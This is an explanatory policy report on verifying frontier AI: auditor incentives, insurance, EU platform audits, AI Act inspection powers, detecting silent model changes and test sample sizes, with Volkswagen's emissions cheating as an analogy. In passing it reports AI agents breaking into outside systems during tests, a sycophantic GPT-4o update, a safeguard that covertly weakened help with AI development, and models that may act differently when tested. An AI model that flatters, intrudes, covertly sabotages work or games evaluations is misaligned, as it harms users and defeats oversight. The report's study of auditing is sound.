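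One objection is that developers would hire their own auditors and, like companies choosing their financial auditors, would have reason to prefer lenient ones. Auditors competing for this work could then cut their prices by doing worse checks.

Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent this. Supervision works if officials can tell a lenient verifier from a strict one, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose each developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year if it uses a lenient verifier, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it uses a strict one. If the lenient verifier has five clients, it would take about 20 years on average for the first catastrophe to expose it. Officials would have to examine the verifier's work instead, for example by repeating a random sample of its tests. They would need some experts of their own, though far fewer than if they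 tested every model themselves.

Another answer is to keep private verifiers but stop developers from choosing or paying them. Anthropic proposed part of this in June 2026, when it called for mandatory independent evaluation. Under its proposal, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, developers would still engage the evaluators, but the government would fund them or arrange funding from a common pool. Evaluators would publish their own view of the risk and any disagreement with the developer, and would generally be free to publish anything else that wasn't confidential. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how it is regulated, but these terms would give evaluators more freedom than the Illinois Act does. AB 1 goes further on the choice of evaluator by giving it to the state.

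### Liability insurance as an alternative

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should have to carry insurance and pay for the harm their systems cause, even when nobody can prove negligence. An insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk, so it would have a financial reason to be strict in checking whether the developer's safeguards worked.

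Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a claim for the full amount. It expects to lose $1 million a year on average and will charge somewhat more than that. If an audit shows that the true chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss rises to $5 million. The insurer would raise the premium, demand better safeguards or refuse to renew the policy, even if the developer had followed its own framework. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the insurer could demand a lower threshold for the biology test.

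However, the insurer has no financial reason to pay for safeguards that would only reduce damage above the policy limit. A disaster that caused $50 billion of damage would cost it the same $1 billion as a much smaller one. The developer could not pay the rest if the damage exceeded its assets. Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases when the same conduct could have led to an uninsurable disaster. Developers would then have a reason to avoid such conduct even if the disaster never happened. This works only if smaller cases occur first and someone can prove in court that the conduct could have led to such a disaster.

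Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to use in estimating the chance of one. They could charge too little for years without finding out, or set premiums so high that only the richest developers could afford them. The insurer of US nuclear plants also has few accidents to base its estimates on, so it uses INPO's grades of each plant to help set premiums. An insurer of AI developers would need comparable assessments and would have to pay someone to carry them out.

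## The European Union: audits of online platforms and inspection of AI models

The European Union already requires yearly outside audits of software that changes constantly. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms, such as YouTube and TikTok, must hire auditors to check whether they follow the act's rules, including those on the algorithms that choose what people see. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The AI Act does not require developers to hire an auditor. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents of 2026, but by 6 December it had not opened formal proceedings against either.

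### How the platform audits work

Article 37 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Each must undergo an audit at least once a year at its own expense (Google, 2025). The company chooses the auditor.

The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. For 12 months before and after the audit, the firm may not sell the company other services related to what it audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, defines these services broadly enough to include a one-off test of a platform's content moderation done for the company's own use. But the firm that audits a company's accounts may also audit its platform. In the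 first round, EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram while also auditing the accounts of their owners, Alphabet and Meta.

Auditors have a right to the data, staff, premises and test environments they need, whereas the Illinois law on AI audits mentions only "materials". Each audited period must also start where the previous one ended.

The auditor judges the company partly by benchmarks the company supplies. Suppose a platform must deal promptly with reports of illegal posts, and its own benchmark is to answer 80% of them within a week. If the auditor finds that the platform met this benchmark but thinks a week is too long, the auditor can give the result "positive with comments", which still means the platform complied. The company has less freedom than a developer in Illinois, because the DSA sets the duties and the company only proposes how to measure them. The published audit reports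 reveal some of these benchmarks, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists them among the reports' useful disclosures.

The auditor rates the company's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to write a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

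### Negative opinions and mostly positive results

Nearly every platform has received a negative overall opinion from its auditor. In the first round, which companies published in late 2024, Wikipedia was the only one of 19 services to avoid a negative opinion. In the second round a year later, 19 services received negative opinions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

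These overall opinions are not very informative, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. The conclusions on individual duties are much more positive. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) gives the following shares.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
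| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, which audited TikTok in the first round, calls this a steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed problems that the first auditors found. But companies choose their auditors, so the negative share could also have fallen because auditors became more lenient or because companies replaced the strict ones.

The social network X replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO after FTI had been more critical than other auditors, including on duties that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) criticizes X for changing its auditor rather than working to implement FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons for the change, but nothing in the DSA prevents a company from dropping an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

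In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It would be useful to know how often the Commission finds a violation where an auditor found none, but auditors have often avoided the comparison. When the Commission is already investigating a duty, an auditor may issue a disclaimer, meaning it gives no opinion, which leaves the Commission without a second view on the issues that concern it most. KPMG issued one in 2024 for TikTok's general duty to protect children.

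### Testing an algorithm that keeps changing

Large platforms must let users turn off recommendations based on profiling and change such options at any time. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors checked these requirements in four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024.

- At YouTube, EY changed the options and compared the recommendations before and after. It concluded that the options had an effect, but the public report doesn't give the size of the effect.
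- At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the options were available and easy to find. Its reports on the two platforms were nearly identical.
- At TikTok, KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes the company had made to its algorithms. It therefore could not tell whether the options had worked throughout the period.

TikTok received a negative conclusion and the other platforms positive ones. Solarova and colleagues point out that the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence reached the negative conclusion, although the other audits faced similar difficulties. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish a pattern, but the incentive is worrying because an auditor that doesn't ask what changed during the year has no gap in the evidence to report.

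KPMG's problem would arise in any audit of an AI developer. If a platform updates its algorithm 300 times in a year and the auditor tests it once, the test covers only one version. To give an opinion on the whole year, the auditor needs records of the other versions, or good evidence that the company tested each one before using it. The Commission's rules take account of this difficulty by requiring auditors to examine internal controls as well as test algorithms, for instance in a simulated environment or by trying to make them fail. If a company broke a rule for only part of the year, the auditor must state this in the report, but cannot do so if the company kept too few records.

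Other checks in the four reports were thin. Platforms must not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY accepted the age that Facebook and Instagram users stated, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of users into adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy" but published neither a method nor an error rate. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain more.

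A platform's own account of its algorithm can also mislead auditors. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations for recommending videos. For accounts that had never posted a comment, TikTok explained 34% of the videos with "You commented on similar videos".

Their alternative is to test the platform from the user's side with simulated accounts. An auditor could, for example, create one account for a 15-year-old and another for a 30-year-old, have both watch the same football videos, and compare the advertisements they receive. A program could repeat this every week and detect a change that a yearly visit would miss. However, small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can alter the result. An auditor could easily test a chatbot this way by sending it the same questions every week, but cannot observe from outside how a developer uses a model internally.

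### The Commission's power to inspect AI models

The AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in California's AB 1. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

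The Commission can now demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission can also fine a company simply for blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

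Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it when it evaluates the model, with at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. By contrast, the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to work with the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. This keeps the test questions secret, so the developer cannot train its next model to answer them.

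The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious harm and the developer appears to have broken the law.

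These powers are much stronger than those of an auditor in Illinois, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to inspect every model or to return each year. The Commission also has few staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as figures on computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

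### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and answers without permission. After release, they must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

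The evaluation before release has two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full risk assessment or has an established safety record. This spares companies from repeating the work for a minor new version, but the company makes the comparison itself, partly from quick benchmark tests. The second covers a company that searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests searching through, for example, a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that sets very high qualifications may not find anyone.

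The Code's evaluators test models, while the Illinois audit is a compliance review, so a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must also send the AI Office a safety report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It has to update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined this explanation. The Code gives several examples:

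- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, perhaps because of further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or the company has built it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the original tests were wrong or no longer apply.

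If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches customers. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

This is stricter than the Illinois rules on modified models, but the company still decides whether a change is material. Whether Anthropic's retrained biology filter for Claude Fable 5 was a material change would be open to dispute. If the safety report relied on the old filter, the new one could have undermined the report's explanation. Anthropic could reply that the explanation held because the new filter still blocked harmful requests. The Code has no equivalent of the eight criteria that a nuclear operator must apply to such a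 question.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

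OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. According to Constantin (2026), who cites a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Uuk writes that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

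On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act covers models under test

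Both companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power to act on the incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. A company becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before then.

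The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would mean little if the duty covered only what happened after release.

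The argument is strongest for a model that the company was already selling when it ran the tests, or that it later released. It is much weaker for the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. If the exemption covers that model, a developer could keep its most dangerous system outside the Act by using it only for internal research.

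## Checking that the released model is still the one that was audited

An auditor who tests a model in March needs a way to tell whether customers still get the same system in June. Developers change the weights, instructions and filters behind a product while keeping its name. Auditors can compare files, use hardware that reports what it is running, or look for changes in the product's answers. Each method misses some changes, and none can establish that a changed system is still safe. That requires new tests, and a very large number of them to confirm a low rate of dangerous answers after every update.

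### Changes behind an unchanged name

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, with a new version under the same name. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's staff recognised the problem within three days, and on 28 April they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

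OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version of GPT-4o had generally done well in automated tests, and that the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. It did not announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. An auditor who had finished testing GPT-4o on 23 April would have had no warning that the update had made the results out of date.

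A product can also get worse even if nobody retrains the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the company's servers in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic. A user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

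In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work less well. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a user had left a session idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. None of them affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, so an auditor testing there would not have detected them.

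Developers sometimes alter answers deliberately. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, it had a safeguard that covertly altered requests about developing new AI models to make its help less useful. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card. After protests, it apologised and made the intervention visible. In late November, some users alleged that Claude was again interfering with such work without telling them. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic promises on its support page to notify users whenever a different model takes over. Users can't easily check the allegation themselves, but an auditor who could inspect the safeguards might be able to.

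### Fingerprints of the files

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. On the day of the tests, an auditor can record hashes of the weights, the system instructions, the filters and the settings. If the hashes match three months later, the files are the same. The auditor doesn't need to take away a copy of the weights, which few developers would allow.

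Matching hashes do not prove that those files are being used to answer customers. During Anthropic's server fault, a correct set of files existed, but some requests went elsewhere. The auditor may also leave something off the list, such as the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. Any change produces a new hash, so a new hash does not show whether the instructions were rewritten or only had a typo corrected.

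Ordinary software has long used hashes to show which version a security warning is about. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that AI services have no equivalent. They call a claim about a system "bound" if people who rely on it later can reliably work out which configuration it describes. If a claim is "unbound", it may be true of the system that was tested, but they can't reliably tell which system that was. In Git, a common tool for tracking software versions, a commit hash always refers to the same version. A branch name moves to each new version, and product names like GPT-4o behave the same way.

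OpenAI's API returns a more precise label with its answers, called a "system fingerprint". Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of it for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names referred to a stable enough configuration, even the dated ones, which are meant to stay fixed. Some of the variation may have come from harmless work on the servers, but an auditor could not have told that from the fingerprint.

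### Signed change logs

A developer can keep a log to explain why a hash changed. For each change, the developer records the old and new hashes, the reason, the test results and the name of the person who approved it, and signs the entry with a cryptographic key. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry. If the developer regularly sends the latest hash to the auditor, the auditor can detect later changes to old entries because the hashes will no longer match. Such a log would record when Anthropic switched to the retrained biology filter for Fable 5 and what tests the filter had passed.

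The signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry is true or that the developer recorded every change. The auditor therefore has to compare the log with the running system, much as power companies must under CIP-010.

A log of changes can be wrong even when the developer is honest. Anthropic's engineers thought their 26 March change to Claude Code was a small efficiency improvement, so the log entry would have described it as one. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic has since built tools that make changes to system instructions easier to review and audit, and says it will run a broad set of tests on every such change to Claude Code.

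### Reports from the hardware

Attestation can show which files a computer is using. Some processors have a protected area that hashes the software and weights loaded into it and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. The auditor compares the signed hashes with those from the audit. The developer does not hold the key, so it can't sign a false report itself.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much the protected mode slows a model down. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on one Nvidia H100 chip. The protected mode reduced total output by about 3% with 64 requests at a time and by about 15% with a single request, though a busy service rarely handles only one request at a time.

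The overhead could be different for a frontier model. Anthropic divides its models across tens of chips or more, and it uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia. Every type would need to support attestation for the auditor to check all copies of a model. Filters and request-routing software often run on separate machines, which would need to support it too. During the fault of August 2025, a server with the wrong settings could have reported them accurately, but the auditor would also have needed to know that the server was receiving ordinary requests.

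Attestation also requires trusting the chip manufacturer. Somebody has to examine the software that the hashes identify, because a signed report that a server is running an unknown program is not much use.

### Mathematical proofs and repeated calculations

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a value calculated from them, similar to a hash. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that those weights gave a particular answer to a particular request. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

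Proving which weights produced an answer takes a lot of computing time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites work from 2022 in which one prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes to prove. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 system that needed several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. That is a large improvement, but still much too slow for every answer from a popular product. An auditor could ask for proofs of a small random sample, which would confirm which weights produced those answers but not whether the answers were safe.

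Repeating the calculation on a trusted copy of the model takes much less computation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two honest runs can give different answers. *DiFR* (2025) therefore gives both runs the same random seed, the number that determines those choices. Nearly every token (a word or part of one) should then match. The method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But it needs the trusted copy, so the auditor of a frontier developer would probably have to run the check on the developer's premises.

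### Comparing answers from outside

Other methods need no help from the developer. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, or online access points, at nine companies that rent out Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves. They sent each endpoint 20 to 25 prompts, collected an average of ten answers to each, and compared these with the reference answers character by character. If an endpoint's answers differed from the reference answers more than the answers within each set differed from one another, the model had probably changed.

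The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Some of these were as far from the original as a different model would be. In simulations, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model about 77% of the time, so some of the other 20 endpoints may have differed too. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the researchers did not share the results with the company before publication.

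A company could cheat by answering only some requests with a different model. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the original, the test raised an alarm hardly more often than it did for the original alone. Anthropic's accidental fault affected a smaller share of requests, at most 16%. A company could also recognise the auditor's standard questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used the same test and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave different answers from the official model. It warns that passing the test does not certify that a company is serving the right model, since the test covers only the samples examined.

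Newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues sent endpoints the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its possible next tokens. Further training changes a model's weights, which shifts these probabilities slightly. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices they used, checking an endpoint every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

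Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the companies what had happened, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method works only on endpoints that reveal the model's output probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

The study found no suspected changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, although Ristea and Mavroudis found OpenAI's system fingerprints unstable. The two studies may have covered different models and periods, or OpenAI may often change its servers in ways that barely affect the answers. In the second case, an auditor who treated every new fingerprint as a new product would do a lot of unnecessary testing.

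In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model without using its token probabilities. They search for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with random sampling turned off, small variations in the calculation cause the model to alternate unpredictably between the two tokens when the prompt is repeated. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same token every time.

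The method uses five such prompts and sends each three times. If the two tied tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token all three times for a given prompt. It will do so for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, because (1/4)⁵ is 1/1,024. Over 23 days of daily checks, the method identified lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for one model by the French developer Mistral to another Mistral model.

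These methods can detect that something has changed, but they cannot identify the change or judge whether it matters. They can also miss important changes. A monitor that used the letter "x" as its prompt would probably not have detected Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's biology filter, because the prompt has nothing to do with biology. To check the claim about biological weapons, an auditor would have to include biology requests in the regular checks and vary them so that the developer could not easily recognise them.

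### How many tests each version needs

Once a change makes the old evidence unreliable, the auditor has to test again. The invented claim used earlier was that a model gives dangerous help on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests about biological weapons. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent requests produce no dangerous answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance first falls below 5% at 2,995 requests. An auditor who sends that many and gets no dangerous answers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

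If the developer updates the product every fortnight and each update makes all the earlier evidence worthless, the auditor needs 26 × 2,995 = 77,870 requests a year. A computer can send them easily, but if an expert spent five minutes grading each answer, the grading would take almost 6,500 hours a year, enough work for three or four full-time staff.

A model within the limit could also fail this test. If its true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of answering 2,995 requests without a dangerous answer. The auditor could allow one dangerous answer, but would then need about 4,740 requests for the same confidence. The 95% confidence also applies to each test separately. A model whose rate stayed at exactly 1 in 1,000 all year would have a 74% chance of passing at least one of the 26 tests.

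After an update, the auditor can save work by keeping any evidence the update does not affect. If the hashes show that only the biology filter has changed, the results of earlier tests of the model without its filter still hold. The auditor has to repeat only the tests of the model and filter together.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and resemble what people send. If a program rewords a hundred questions 30 times each, the resulting 3,000 requests may provide little more evidence than the original hundred. The calculation also assumes that graders recognise every dangerous answer. If graders miss a fifth of these answers, the auditor needs about 3,740 requests instead of 2,995. Finally, it assumes that the model responds to test requests as it does to any others, but the model may respond differently if it detects that it is being tested.

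The assumption that requests are random fails when attackers choose them. Suppose one wording in 2,000 gets past the safeguards. An auditor who tests random wordings will measure a rate of about 1 in 2,000, and the developer's claim is true. But an attacker can have a program try wordings until one works, which takes about 2,000 attempts on average. That wording may then work nearly every time. If the attacker posts it online, the rate among real requests could rise above 1 in 1,000.

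Sending more random requests would not solve this problem, so the auditor also needs skilled people to attack the safeguards, and should report how long they took to find a reliable way through. A finding such as "two experts found no general method in 200 hours" is better evidence of what a determined person could do than a failure rate is.

### How long a bad change can last

If an auditor checks a system at regular intervals of length *T*, and a harmful change is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks, the change will be in place for an average of *T*/2 before the next check. With yearly checks, that is six months.

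If people send a model a million requests about biological weapons a year and an update raises the rate of dangerous answers to 1 in 200, the model will give 2,500 dangerous answers in six months. With weekly checks, the average wait between the update and the next check is three and a half days, in which the model will give about 48.

These averages assume that every check detects the change. If each check has only a 50% chance of doing so, the average delay is three times as long, or one and a half intervals. The averages also assume that changes happen at random times, but a developer who knows the date of the next visit can make a risky change the day after it, and the change may then go undetected for almost the whole interval. Unannounced checks reduce this risk.

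Some harmful changes disappear before the next check. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days. One check a year on a random date would have had about a 1% chance of falling in that period, while a weekly check would have had a 57% chance. To detect the problem, the check would also have had to test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's own tests did not do.

### Findings that lapse

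Findings that lapse automatically, as Brundage and colleagues propose, need precise conditions. For the biology claim, they might look like this:

| The finding holds while | How the auditor would learn of a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| the weights match the hash from the audit | attestation from the servers | the whole finding lapses |
| the biology filter and system instructions stay the same | the signed log and regular biology requests | the measured rate lapses, but tests of the unfiltered model stand |
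| all requests go to the audited system | attestation of the routing software | the finding excludes requests that go elsewhere |
| nobody knows a reliable way round the safeguards | incident reports and attacks by experts | the auditor suspends the finding and tests the new method |
| the tests are less than six months old | the calendar | the measured rate lapses |

If any change to the model invalidates an audit finding, most findings will be out of date within days, and customers will learn to ignore the notices saying so. If only a "significant" change does, the developer will usually be the first to judge what is significant.

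The developer and the auditor could agree beforehand on limits to changes, as medical companies and the FDA do in change control plans. For example, the finding could still apply after a biology filter was retrained if the filter still blocked at least 99% of a set of harmful requests that the auditor kept secret.

Brundage and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of review. Auditors would conduct periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture and how it makes decisions. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest, including settings and the API's behaviour.

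This combination could greatly reduce the testing. If monitoring and the change log showed that only four of the 26 fortnightly updates could affect answers about biology, the auditor would need 11,980 requests a year instead of 77,870. But if the monitoring missed a relevant change, the auditor would go on vouching for a system that customers no longer used.

Customers also need to know when a finding lapses. A developer that advertised a favourable audit has little reason to announce that the findings no longer apply. The auditor could keep a public page that shows whether each finding is current, suspended or lapsed, and update it without the developer's permission.

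## Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use: Volkswagen's diesel cars and AI models

Some products behave differently during tests, so an auditor can confirm that a product has not changed since the audit and still be wrong about how it behaves in use. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and weaken the pollution controls the rest of the time. The company admitted this in 2015, and the European Union now tests new cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. AI models increasingly recognise tests too, although how this affects their behaviour is much less clear.

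### How the cars recognised the test

In an official emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. Using the same schedule for every car makes the results comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise, as does the fact that the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If the pattern matched a test, the pollution controls worked fully. Otherwise the car switched to a setting that let out far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Running the controls fully all the time would have used more fuel and worn out parts sooner, or made owners of some models refill a tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid more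 often.

The research that exposed Volkswagen's fraud was meant to show that diesel cars sold in the United States were cleaner than European ones. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected this result and hired researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them in a laboratory.

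The researchers published these results in May 2014 without accusing Volkswagen of cheating, since a fault could have had the same effect. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's air regulator then ran its own test on updated cars, repeating one part of the standard test many times. Emissions rose during the test, even though the exhaust equipment was warm enough to work. The regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted cheating. The EPA at first counted 482,000 affected cars in the United States, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit. Models with larger engines later brought the total to about 590,000.

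Official tests had missed the problem for years because they all used the laboratory schedules that the software recognised. US manufacturers already had to retest some customers' cars after a few years of driving, but they also ran these tests on laboratory rollers. In Europe, the manufacturer supplied the car for the test and paid the laboratory. In 2011, the European Commission's own scientists had published road measurements that showed diesel cars emitting well above the limits. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that authorities had known for years about the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but that none had searched for illegal software before the scandal.

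### Road tests and checks on cars already in use

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory one. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, carrying measuring equipment. The road test is much harder for software to distinguish from an ordinary journey. But the rules still restrict the temperature, altitude and how aggressively the tester may drive, so a manufacturer can design a car that pollutes more outside those conditions. At first, the rules also allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU later cut this to 1.43 times the limit.

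A manufacturer could still prepare a special car for approval, so authorities now also choose and test cars already on the market. Since September 2020, each EU country has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, though only some of these checks concern emissions. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Within days of announcing the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, but it did not tell them what the tests would be.

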